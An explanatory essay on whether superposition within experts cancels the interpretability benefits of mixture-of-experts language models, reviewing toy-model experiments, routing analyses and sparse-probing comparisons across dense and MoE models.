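# Does superposition inside modules cancel the interpretability gains of modular language models?

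## The objection and the terms it rests on

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. The smallest obvious part is the neuron, a single number inside a layer that changes with the input, but neurons have turned out to be poor units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

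In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them run for any given token (a word or a piece of a word). *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists the specifications of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, as 48 layers with 128 experts in each and 768 neurons per expert. That makes 98,304 expert neurons per layer. The question is whether dividing these neurons into experts helps an analyst understand any more of the layer than if they came in a single block.

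Many researchers expect superposition inside modules to cancel the interpretability gains of modular language models. They object that dividing a model into experts only moves the difficulty, because each expert is itself a network whose neurons mix unrelated things. The same dispute arises for other kinds of modules. A module here is any explicitly separated part of a network: an expert, a small adapter added in fine-tuning, or a cluster of neurons that results from training for modularity.

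### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the starting point for most of this debate, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three more precise definitions. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too broad, since "cat plus car" would qualify. Counting only concepts that humans understand excludes any property a network represents that people have not yet discovered. They settled loosely on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. Researchers have not agreed on a better one, so any claim about how many features a model has is imprecise.

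The geometry of features is better defined. A layer's activations form a vector, and researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in that space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the two directions. Neurons are the axes of the space. The layer applies its nonlinear function to each axis separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with the axes than with other directions.

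A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other. If the angles can be slightly off, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. The overlap between these directions causes interference, in which one feature spuriously activates another.

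Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated inputs x with n features, each one zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed x into a shorter vector h = Wx of m dimensions, then reconstructed it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The training loss was Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Because the researchers had made up the features, they knew what the true features were, which nobody knows for a real language model.

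In one example, a network has two dimensions in which to represent five features. When the features are nearly always on, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature is absent four times in five, it stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

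The pentagon shows what interference amounts to. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour, and at about −0.81 on each of the two corners opposite. The ReLU deletes the negative readings for free, and a small negative bias b trims the positive ones. This filtering works well as long as one feature is on at a time and worse when several are on together. If features occur independently and each is present 10% of the time, a particular pair coincides in only 1% of inputs; at 1% each, a pair coincides once in ten thousand. So as features get rarer, the cost of sharing falls much faster than the benefit of having them. Elhage and colleagues also defined the share of a dimension that a feature gets:

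Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a member of an opposite pair 1/2, and a corner of the pentagon 2/5.

In further experiments, Elhage and colleagues found that when features tend to occur together, the networks represented them at right angles where possible. Features that never occur together were represented in ways that interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks.

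### Mixed neurons without superposition

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to one. The unit can be a neuron, an expert or an adapter direction, and an expert can be polysemantic while its neurons are not.

When a layer holds more features than neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic. The reverse inference fails, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) both point out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, Python code with strength a and French text with strength b, and suppose the neurons read

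n₁ = (a + b)/√2 and n₂ = (a − b)/√2.

The features are not aligned with the neurons, so both neurons respond to both features, which makes them polysemantic. But the two feature directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, are orthogonal, so the features don't interfere with each other, and an analyst who knows the rotation can recover a = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 without error.

Bricken and colleagues give a harder example. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never coincide, and each predicts a different next token. The network has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron.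 This isn't superposition either, because A and B share a single direction instead of having separate, overlapping ones. Nothing later in the network can distinguish them, and no rotation can separate them.

A drop in polysemanticity, which shows up as cleaner neurons, does not show that superposition fell, or vice versa. The terms are easy to confuse. For example, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) explicitly defines "more monosemantic" as having less superposition, whether or not the features line up with neurons.

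### Experts, adapters and sparse autoencoders

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In an ordinary ("dense") model, part of each layer is one wide feed-forward network that processes every token. An MoE layer replaces it with N experts E₁ to E_N and a router, a small linear map that scores the experts for the token at hand and selects the highest-scoring ones. The output of the layer is

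y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

where x is the token's vector and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives expert i, zero for every expert it did not select. Each expert computes a vector of intermediate activations and projects it back to the width of the residual stream. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call the entries of that intermediate vector the expert's neurons, and they define routing sparsity as the number of active experts divided by the total, so that a lower value means sparser routing. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts per token according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the value is 0.0625.

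A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a much thinner module. Engineers freeze a weight matrix W and train two narrow matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. If W measures 2,048 by 2,048 and the adapter has rank 16, A reduces the input to 16 numbers and B expands those back to 2,048. Training adjusts 65,536 numbers, where full fine-tuning would adjust 4.2 million. Any change that fine-tuning makes at this layer has to pass through those 16 numbers, much as the five toy features had to pass through two.

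The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for taking superposition apart after training. It rewrites an activation vector as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where the dᵢ are directions from a large learned dictionary and the fᵢ, the latents, are mostly zero for any one input. During training the SAE pays a penalty for reconstructing x badly and another for using many latents at once. Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries on a layer of 512 neurons, with sizes from 512 latents up to 131,072. The researcher picks the size, so a latent is a candidate feature, and the number of latents is not a measurement of how many features exist.

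### The objection in premises

1. A language model represents far more features than it has modules.
2. Each module has limited width: 768 neurons in the expert above, 16 directions in the adapter.
3. Training favours packing together features that rarely occur at the same time.
4. So each module stays polysemantic, and an analyst who opens one meets the old problem at a smaller size.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives the counting step in its simplest form. Typical MoE layers have between 8 and 128 experts. Text contains far more fine-grained categories than that (medicine alone includes anatomy, diseases and medical procedures), so by the pigeonhole principle several categories must go to the same expert.

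This is hard to dispute, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. An expert that handled all of medicine and nothing else would satisfy the pigeonhole principle, yet its role could still be described by a short label. The argument also doesn't show that neurons are polysemantic, since an expert that receives 500 categories has 768 neurons to spread them over. Counting alone shows that only if there are more features than neurons, which requires a separate calculation. The table applies three of the ratios that Bricken and colleagues used for their dictionaries to the Qwen3 layer, assuming that each feature belongs to one expert and that all experts hold equally many. The results are only illustrative, because the ratios come from a one-layer model and nobody has shown that they hold for Qwen3.

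| Features per neuron | Features in the layer | Features in each of 128 experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98,304 | 768 |
| 8 | 786,432 | 6,144 |
| 256 | 25,165,824 | 196,608 |

Even in the top row, each expert has 768 features, so the claim that each expert must hold many features is true for any plausible feature count. In that row, though, every feature could have its own neuron. Whether neurons must represent more than one feature depends on the ratio of features to neurons, which nobody knows.

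That ratio is also the same before and after the cut. The objection is most persuasive here, because dividing 98,304 neurons into 128 groups creates no neurons and removes no features. The cut does change which features can interfere with each other, an effect measured in the toy models with experts. A finer cut does not help by itself either. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that the later Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B has 256 routed experts per layer, each 512 neurons wide. Its experts are more numerous and narrower, but this calculation depends on their total width, which is 131,072 neurons.

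But engineers build MoE models to get more neurons for the same computation, not to divide up a dense model of the same size. A token in Qwen3-30B-A3B passes through 8 experts, or 6,144 neurons per layer, and a dense layer that used the same computation per token would have about 6,144 neurons in total. If the layer represents 786,432 features, the dense version has to fit 128 features to a neuron and the MoE version 8. The result of the counting argument therefore depends on the comparison. The MoE model has as many features per neuron as a dense model of equal total size, but it has sixteen times as many neurons as a dense model that uses the same computation per token. In the second comparison, some of any improvement in the neurons' interpretability may come from the extra neurons and have little to do with the separation between experts.

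The premise about packing also needs a qualification. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives a toy example in which each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. The two kinds of text never coincide, and other information in the residual stream determines which meaning applies, so sharing neurons causes almost no interference. If a router sent only Python to an expert, that expert would have no romance-novel features to pack, and the features it did receive would coincide more often, so sharing would cause more interference. If the router instead sends both kinds of text to the same expert, the full incentive to share returns, and Lasy and colleagues give reasons to expect routers to do this. Even where sharing causes little interference, packing is not universal. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) found in its own small models that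 many features got either a full dimension or none, depending on their importance. A module can therefore be polysemantic and still contain a good number of neurons that each represent a single feature.

The cut does not divide the residual stream. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the stream has 2,048 dimensions, and all 128 experts read from it and write to it, so any superposition there is present in every expert's input.

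### The original hope

The paper that supplied the theory behind the objection also contains the best early argument against it. Elhage and colleagues observed that superposition is useful because neurons take compute. A dense model runs every neuron on every token, so a neuron dedicated to a rare feature wastes compute most of the time. A model that could skip its German-specific neurons on French text would save that compute. If a model used compute only for the neurons that fire, it could split any polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without using more compute, and superposition would no longer have an advantage. MoE models achieve part of this saving, so Elhage and colleagues wrote that "we should expect MoE models to have less superposition".

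They cautioned that real MoE models switch neurons on and off in blocks, so the saving is available only where the rarity of features fits the blocks. They presented MoE as an illustration that competitive models without superposition might be possible, not as the recommended route. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a stronger suggestion about the experts themselves, that individual experts may become interpretable if there are enough of them and their activation is sparse enough.

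A year after the toy-model experiments, several of the same researchers at Anthropic had abandoned the architectural approach. Bricken and colleagues report training models so sparse that only one neuron was active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, for the reason given in the four-feature example above. The researchers also report that cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, favors mixed neurons. Under squared error, the loss used in the 2022 experiments, a clean neuron can do as well as a mixed one. A toy model may therefore look cleaner than a language model with the same architecture would.

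They concluded that changes of architecture cannot produce *fully* monosemantic language models, which is consistent with the 2022 prediction of less superposition. If both are right, MoE models would have somewhat cleaner neurons that still fall well short of one meaning each. Measurements are needed to determine how much cleaner they would be.

### What would count as a gain

People who disagree about modular models are often talking about different benefits. One is cleaner neurons, meaning a neuron inside a module responds to fewer unrelated features than one in a comparable dense model. Another is a describable role, meaning a short label captures something the module as a whole does, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. The third is less to search, meaning an analyst has fewer units or combinations of units to examine when explaining a behaviour or the whole model.

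Cleaner neurons do not guarantee that an expert has a describable role. An expert could contain 768 perfectly monosemantic neurons, half of them for chemistry and half for tennis. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts do have roles, but their argument adds a separate condition, that the router sends each expert a coherent family of inputs. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) find something close to the chemistry and tennis split in six trained models. For each sample of text, they ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the output and kept the top 6.25%. These sets overlapped by 58–74% for two samples from the same domain and by 15–24% for samples from different domains. Each domain's neurons were spread across experts that each served several domains. A neuron can matter mostly for mathematics without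 having a single meaning, so this is evidence that the neurons are organized, not that they are monosemantic. Conversely, an expert could do nothing but close brackets while every neuron in it responds to a mix of bracket types and contexts.

The size of the search can vary independently of both. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to list all of a model's features because a safety claim such as "no feature for deception takes part in this computation" covers every feature. If every expert neuron in Qwen3-30B-A3B represented a single feature, that list would still have 48 × 98,304 entries, about 4.7 million. Conversely, an analyst can use the router's choices to rule out 120 of the 128 experts in a layer for a given token, even if each neuron in the other eight represents several features. But an analyst making a claim about all inputs can't rule out any of the 128.

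## Toy mixture-of-experts models: interference confined to each expert

Dividing a layer into experts doesn't change the ratio of features to neurons, but it does change which features can interfere with each other. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson add experts and a router to the toy networks of 2022. They report that the networks with experts have less superposition than dense ones, which counts against the objection that superposition inside modules cancels the interpretability gains.

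### The set-up

The inputs and the dense network are those of the 2022 experiments, with one matrix W that compresses an input x of n features into m dimensions. The MoE network has E experts, each with its own matrix Wᵉ and its own m dimensions, and a router that scores the experts from x and keeps the top k. If k = 1 and expert e wins, the reconstruction is, up to the router's weighting,

x′ = ReLU((Wᵉ)ᵀWᵉx + b).

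Training minimizes the same importance-weighted squared error as before and adjusts the router and the experts together.

The MoE formula differs from the dense one only in replacing WᵀW with (Wᵉ)ᵀWᵉ, and this change is the only theoretical reason to expect less interference. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap between features i and j, so in a dense network every feature can interfere with every other. In the MoE network, directions that belong to different experts never appear in the same product, so a feature that the router sends to expert 2 can interfere only with the other features sent there.

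With k = 1, the router sends an input x to expert e if (wₑ − wⱼ)·x > 0 for every other expert j, where wₑ is the router's row of weights for expert e. Multiplying x by a positive number preserves this condition, and so does taking a weighted average of two inputs that satisfy it, so each expert receives a convex cone of inputs.

The smallest example in the paper has two features and three experts of one dimension each. Chaudhari and colleagues trained it from three starting points. In one run, the router sent every input to the same expert, and the loss was 0.08. In another, it sent inputs with feature 1 to a second expert, and the loss was 0.04. In the best run, with a loss of 0.025, one expert received the inputs with only feature 1, another those with only feature 2, and the third those with both. So the best network separates the features when they occur alone, but the third expert also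 represents both.

### Two measures of superposition

The first measure is the share of a dimension that a feature gets, now calculated inside one expert:

Dᵢᵉ = ‖Wᵢᵉ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢᵉ·Wⱼᵉ)²

Wᵢᵉ is the direction of feature i in expert e. The same feature can score 1 in one expert and close to 0 in another.

The second measure, features per dimension, is an average over a whole network. A feature that the network represents has a direction of length close to 1, and a feature that it drops has a length close to 0. Adding up the squared lengths therefore roughly counts the represented features, and for a dense network the measure is

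‖W‖²_F / m

where ‖W‖²_F is the sum of all squared entries of W. Elhage and colleagues plotted the inverse of this ratio. The version for MoE networks uses the experts' matrices and carries an extra factor of 1/k.

That factor is harmless if the numerator adds up the k active experts, because it then turns a sum into an average. But if the numerator stays the same while k grows, going from k = 1 to k = 2 halves the measure even though no feature direction has moved. In the networks behind Chaudhari and colleagues' loss curves, k rises from 1 to 2 to 5 as the number of experts rises from 4 to 10 to 20, so the factor falls from 1 to 0.2. A decline in features per dimension across networks like these would therefore be weak evidence by itself. It is safer to use Dᵢᵉ, which contains no k, or to compare networks with the same k.

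Both measures depend only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them. The toy networks apply no nonlinear function to their compressed dimensions, so rotating those dimensions and adjusting the weights to match changes individual neurons but leaves both measures and the network's outputs the same. When the paper calls an MoE network more monosemantic, it means that features have more space to themselves, and an analyst might still not find cleaner neurons.

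### Fewer pairs, packed more tightly

Suppose a network represents 20 features. In a dense network, any two can interfere, which makes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs. If a router divides the features among three experts in groups of 7, 7 and 6, there are 21 + 21 + 15 = 57 possible pairs. Each feature can then interfere with 5 or 6 others instead of 19.

The total number of dimensions has not changed, though. If the dense network has 6 dimensions and each of the three experts has 2, the dense network has 3.3 features per dimension, and the experts have 3.5, 3.5 and 3. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the sum of squared overlaps between n directions of length one in m dimensions, counting each pair twice. This bound is 46.7 for the dense network and 17.5 + 17.5 + 12 = 47 for the experts combined.

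The near-equality is no accident. With an exactly equal split, E experts have n/E features and m/E dimensions each, and their minimum overlaps add up to

E × (n/E)(n/E − m/E) / (m/E) = n(n − m)/m

which is the dense figure again. So routing does not lower the least possible total overlap when the network keeps all its features and divides them evenly. It concentrates that total in fewer pairs. At the minimum, the average squared overlap of a pair rises from 0.12 to 0.41.

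The smaller scope of interference could still help an analyst who wants to know what else might be activating a feature. The analyst has 6 candidates to check instead of 19 and can identify them from the router's choice, but each candidate is more likely to be responsible than before.

The 190 pairs are also a maximum that dense networks seldom reach. Elhage and colleagues found that their dense toy networks often sorted features into groups, such as pairs pointing in opposite directions. The groups were at right angles to each other, so features in different groups did not interfere. For example, eight features fit into six dimensions as two opposite pairs and four features with a dimension each, and only the two opposite pairs interfere. Dense training can thus produce separate blocks without experts, but an analyst has to discover them, whereas the architecture of an MoE network shows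 where its blocks are.

### Fewer features and a higher loss

Chaudhari and colleagues compared a dense network of 6 dimensions with an MoE network of the same total width, split into 3 experts of 2 dimensions each. Of 20 features, the dense network represented 10 and the MoE network 8. They also found that superposition fell further as they added experts.

Part of this gain comes from representing fewer features. Both networks have 6 dimensions in total, so going from 10 features to 8 lowers the number of features per dimension from 1.67 to 1.33, a fall of the same 20%. The lower bound gives a rough check on how much of the gain comes from routing instead. The table assumes that the three experts split their eight features 3, 3 and 2.

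| Features and dimensions | Pairs that can interfere | Least possible total of squared overlaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 in one block of 6 | 45 | 6.7 |
| 8 in one block of 6 | 28 | 2.7 |
| 8 in three blocks of 2 | 7 | 3.0 |

A dense network that dropped two features could get its total overlap as low as the MoE network's or lower. Routing's contribution in this example is to reduce the number of possible pairs from 28 to 7.

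The MoE network may drop features because an input can contain features from different experts. If only one expert runs and each feature belongs to one expert, an input with two such features loses one of them. In the 7, 7 and 6 split, this applies to 133 of the 190 feature pairs (70%). A dense network would instead reconstruct both features with some distortion. The MoE network can avoid the loss by storing a common feature in several experts, as in the two-feature example, but the copies use up dimensions that other features could have used.

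The losses are consistent with this. Chaudhari and colleagues compared a dense network of 20 dimensions with three MoE networks on 100 equally important features, averaging five runs at each level of feature sparsity. The MoE networks had 4 experts of 5 dimensions, 10 experts of 2 dimensions and 20 experts of 1 dimension. The dense network had a lower loss than the MoE networks at every sparsity level, by about 0.03 to 0.08, and the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. In their abstract, Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that MoE models may become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

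The gap in loss also makes it harder to attribute the reduction in superposition to routing. Elhage and colleagues noted that penalizing a dense toy network's hidden activations easily removes superposition but raises the loss. The informative control would be a dense network penalized enough to match the MoE network's loss. If the dense network still had more superposition, the reduction could be attributed to the router.

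The MoE networks had much less computation in this comparison, using 5, 4 and 5 dimensions on each input while the dense network used all 20. But the 2022 prediction of less superposition concerned models with equal computation. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, made that kind of comparison with small trained language models, giving the dense and MoE versions equal numbers of active parameters. The toy comparison is the stricter test of the objection, because equal total width rules out the explanation that the MoE network had more room.

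### A gradual decline instead of a threshold

As a feature's sparsity and importance changed, the dense toy networks switched abruptly between dropping it, making it share a dimension, and giving it a dimension of its own. Chaudhari and colleagues looked for the same abrupt changes in MoE networks with k = 1 and did not find them, even with only two experts. Routing sparsity, the fraction of experts that are active, predicted superposition better than feature sparsity or importance did, and networks with sparser routing had less superposition. They concluded that it is misleading to think of an MoE network as a collection of dense ones.

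They trained ten networks for each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss, but the results still varied more between neighbouring settings as they added experts. They attribute this to the instability of MoE training. That instability could also blur a real boundary.

If superposition really does decline gradually as experts are added, that is a drawback for interpretability. Elhage and colleagues saw hope in sharp boundaries because they imply a region with no superposition. Researchers could then push a network into that region and list its features. A gradual decline doesn't guarantee that such a region exists. Adding experts would make the features somewhat easier to separate, but an analyst would still need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder for the remainder.

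### Which experts hold a clean feature

Chaudhari and colleagues also proposed defining an expert as specialized in a feature if the router sends it the inputs that contain only that feature and the expert represents the feature with relatively little overlap. To see whether the first condition leads to the second, they set the router's starting weights by hand in networks with 20 features and 4 experts of 5 dimensions.

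When each expert started with a single feature, it represented only that feature cleanly after training. When the first expert was assigned the five most important features, the second the next five, and so on, the first expert represented four of its five cleanly, and the other three experts represented none of theirs cleanly. When the assignment was shuffled to spread the important features across experts, each expert represented only its most important feature or features cleanly. When all features were equally important, every expert put all of them in superposition, although its assigned features still overlapped less than average, by about one standard deviation.

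These results suggest that a favourable start can influence where clean features end up. They are weaker evidence on whether routing makes features clean. The runs used S = 0.1, so each feature was present in nine out of ten inputs, and a typical input contained 18 of the 20 features. Dense networks also avoid superposition when features are this common, and many features of language are far rarer.

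In a larger experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues trained networks with 100 features and 10 experts of 10 dimensions each. In 100 networks, the router started with ordinary random weights. In another 100, they assigned features to each expert at the start. This gave 1,000 experts of each kind. The last two columns of the table describe the experts that ended up with exactly one clean feature.

| Starting router | Experts with no clean feature | Clean features per network, at most | Inputs containing the feature that go to this expert | Inputs containing only the feature that go to this expert |
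| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 46.1% | 7.1 | 17.9% | 67.2% |
| Assigned features | 33.5% | 10.1 | 23.9% | 100% |

The third column is the total number of clean features across all the experts, divided by the 100 networks. Ten experts with 10 dimensions each have enough dimensions in total to give each of the 100 features its own, yet a randomly initialized network ended up with at most about 7 clean features, and nearly half of its experts had none. The total width is misleading because each input passes through only one expert, whose 10 dimensions have to represent everything in that input.

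The fourth column is evidence against a strict partition. The average expert handled close to 10% of all inputs, so an expert with one clean feature received that feature about twice as often as chance would predict. But even with a favourable start, about 76% of the inputs that contained the feature went to other experts. An analyst who found the expert and read its clean direction correctly could explain the feature when it appeared alone, but only about a quarter of its appearances alongside other features.

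### Clean experts in principle

In theory, adding enough experts can always eliminate superposition within them. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a construction for networks with k = 1, assuming that no input contains more features than an expert has dimensions. They create a separate expert for every combination of features that could occur together. The router sends each input to the expert for its combination, and that expert gives each feature its own dimension, so the network reconstructs the input without superposition or loss.

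The drawback of this construction is the number of experts it needs. With 20 features and 2 dimensions per expert, it needs one expert for each of the 190 pairs of features, and each feature appears in 19 of them. With 100 features and 10 dimensions per expert, it needs about 17 trillion.

This extreme case shows that cleaner parts do not guarantee a smaller search. Every direction in every expert has one meaning, but an analyst who wants to know everything the network does with a feature must examine a tenth of all the experts, whether there are 190 or 17 trillion. For a single input the search is tiny, because the router selects the one expert that matters. Trained networks have far fewer experts and must compromise, but the two-feature example and the routing percentages suggest that they also keep copies of a feature in several places.

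### From clean inputs to the residual stream

The toy router's input x contains one number per feature, so it can detect feature 12 by putting all its weight on the twelfth entry. A language model's router reads the residual stream instead, where the features are already in superposition. A row of router weights that points along one feature also picks up every other feature that overlaps with it, so interference already affects which expert runs.

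A real router also uses only part of its input. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) separates the residual stream at each layer into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that doesn't. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router has 128 rows of weights, one per expert, and the stream has 2,048 dimensions. The router's scores can therefore depend on at most 128 dimensions, so at least 1,920 have no effect on its choice in that layer. The selected expert still processes all 2,048. If two features differ only in the part that doesn't affect the scores, the router can't send them to different experts, however badly they interfere. In the six models the paper examines, a very small subspace, which changes from layer to layer, dominates the routing.

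Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, tested whether each expert has its own region of directions in six trained MoE models, including a base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, they found the 128-dimensional subspace that best described how the inputs routed to it vary. They then divided the average distance between different experts' subspaces by the typical distance between an expert's overall subspace and the subspaces of small neighbourhoods of its own inputs. If each expert had its own region, this ratio would be well above 1. Across 18 layers it ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, with a median of 0.969.

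However, the experts were not interchangeable. The selected experts' subspaces described a token better than those of comparable alternatives in all 18 layers, though in some by only about 1%. The overlap also does not prove that experts share features. In the toy networks, each feature has its own input axis, so experts with different features would have different subspaces. In a superposed stream, two experts could receive entirely different features whose directions span much the same space. The experts may therefore still divide up the stream's features, even though they do not neatly divide its dimensions.

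The toy networks also omit the load-balancing loss commonly used in real models to spread inputs evenly across experts. Lasy and colleagues argue that, with small training batches, this loss can make a router send dissimilar inputs to the same expert. That would work against the neat assignments that Chaudhari and colleagues obtained by choosing the starting weights.

Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and write that their methods do not scale naturally to larger models. Both of their measures require knowing the direction of every feature in every expert, and nobody knows these directions for a language model. Herbst and colleagues instead measured how well a single neuron in a trained expert can detect a concept, which requires only labelled examples of that concept.

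## Neurons inside trained experts: the probing evidence

The best evidence against the objection comes from trained language models. Herbst and colleagues found that expert neurons in MoE models are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. They also found less polysemanticity in models with sparser routing, as expected from the toy experiments. They conclude that analysts can treat a whole expert as one unit and summarize its role in a single sentence.

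### How k-sparse probing works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons. Herbst and colleagues take this method from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Probing for a property, such as whether a token belongs to a LaTeX superscript, takes four steps.

1. Run the model on tokens with the property and tokens without it, and record the activation hⱼ of every neuron j.
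2. For each neuron, compute aⱼ = |mean of hⱼ with the property − mean of hⱼ without it|.
3. Keep the k neurons with the largest aⱼ.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those k activations, and test it on tokens that played no part in the fitting.

The test score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged tokens that have the property) and recall R (the share of tokens with the property that the probe flags):

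F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A probe that catches 90 of 100 superscript tokens and raises 30 false alarms has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.82.

If a single neuron represents the property, the probe scores almost as well with k = 1 as with k = 64. If the model spreads superscripts over twenty neurons that also respond to other things, the score starts low and climbs as k grows. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* explains that high recall with low precision suggests the neuron is polysemantic or represents something broader than the property, while high precision with low recall suggests it represents something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French.

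### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Herbst and colleagues probed six MoE models and six dense ones for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX concepts, 20 code concepts such as loops and comments, and 10 simple text properties such as containing a digit. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. In the MoE models, they probed each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. They trained the probes on 75% of the tokens and tested them on the rest, with k doubling from 1 to 64. For each concept and each k, they reported the best layer of a dense model and the best expert anywhere in an MoE model.

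They paired models with similar numbers of active parameters, the parameters that process a given token. OLMoE-1B-7B, for example, has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion per token, according to *OLMoE* (2024), so they paired it with the dense OLMo-1B. In the four main pairings, average F1 scores were between roughly 0.8 and 1.0. The MoE models did better in all four categories of concept, especially at k = 1, where their best experts were often close to perfect. The MoE models' scores also varied less across concepts.

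MoE models have more total parameters than their dense counterparts, which could by itself explain the difference. Herbst and colleagues therefore also compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model of about the same total size that uses seven times as many parameters per token. OLMoE still did clearly better, which they take as strong evidence that sparse routing, not capacity, is the main cause.

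Their other argument for routing is that scores improved as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of its 8 experts per token for a routing sparsity of 0.25, outscored its dense counterparts but scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a routing sparsity of about 0.06. This trend is based on few models. The plot has four ratios: 0.06, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.25. If experts that run on every token count as active, the listed configurations match these ratios, with three models at 0.12 and one at each of the others. Mixtral, the only model at 0.25, is also the only one that the researchers ran at 8-bit precision.

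### The best of many candidates

The highest of a thousand scores tends to be higher than the highest of thirty, even if the two sets have the same average. Comparing models by their best layer or best expert therefore favours the model with more candidates. Herbst and colleagues list the configurations, so the candidates can be counted. The last column gives the average number of test tokens used for each score.

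| Model | Parts with their own probe | Neurons per part | Neurons in total | Test tokens per part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 16 layers | 8,192 | 131,072 | 1,250 |
| OLMo-7B | 32 layers | 11,008 | 352,256 | 1,250 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 layers | 9,728 | 350,208 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 experts | 14,336 | 3,670,016 | 313 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 experts | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 156 |
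| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 experts | 768 | 4,718,592 | 78 |

*OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) confirms that OLMo-7B has 32 layers with 11,008 hidden units each. OLMoE thus has three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, although the two models are about the same size, because each neuron in OLMo-7B reads from and writes to a wider residual stream and so needs more parameters. The comparison controls for total parameters but not for OLMoE's extra neurons, which could by themselves account for the cleaner results. The models also differ in training data, since OLMo-7B learned from a dataset called Dolma and OLMoE from a later mix.

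The gap in the number of probes is wider still, at 1,024 against 32. It matters because, at k = 1, the method takes only one neuron from each part of the model, the one with the largest difference in mean activation, and that neuron may not be the best detector. One neuron might average 6 on superscripts and 3 elsewhere, but vary so much that the two groups overlap. Another might be 0.5 on every superscript and 0 elsewhere, which makes it a perfect detector, but the method would take the first because its difference is 3 rather than 0.5. The method keeps one of every 11,008 neurons in OLMo-7B and one of every 1,024 in OLMoE, then picks among them by F1 score. A perfect detector with low activations is therefore more likely to be selected in OLMoE.

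Chance errors in the test scores bias the comparison in the same direction. Herbst and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing the best expert. If they chose it by the test scores they report, some of the winning margin is luck. Suppose every probe in both models had a true accuracy of 85%. The highest-scoring of 1,024 independent probes would get about 94% with 156 test tokens each, while the highest-scoring of 32 would get about 87% with 1,250 test tokens each. The models would then differ by seven points even though their neurons were equally good. The real bias is probably smaller, because probes differ in quality and only a few are good enough to get the top score. Chance also can't easily explain why dense models failed to represent some concepts well at all.

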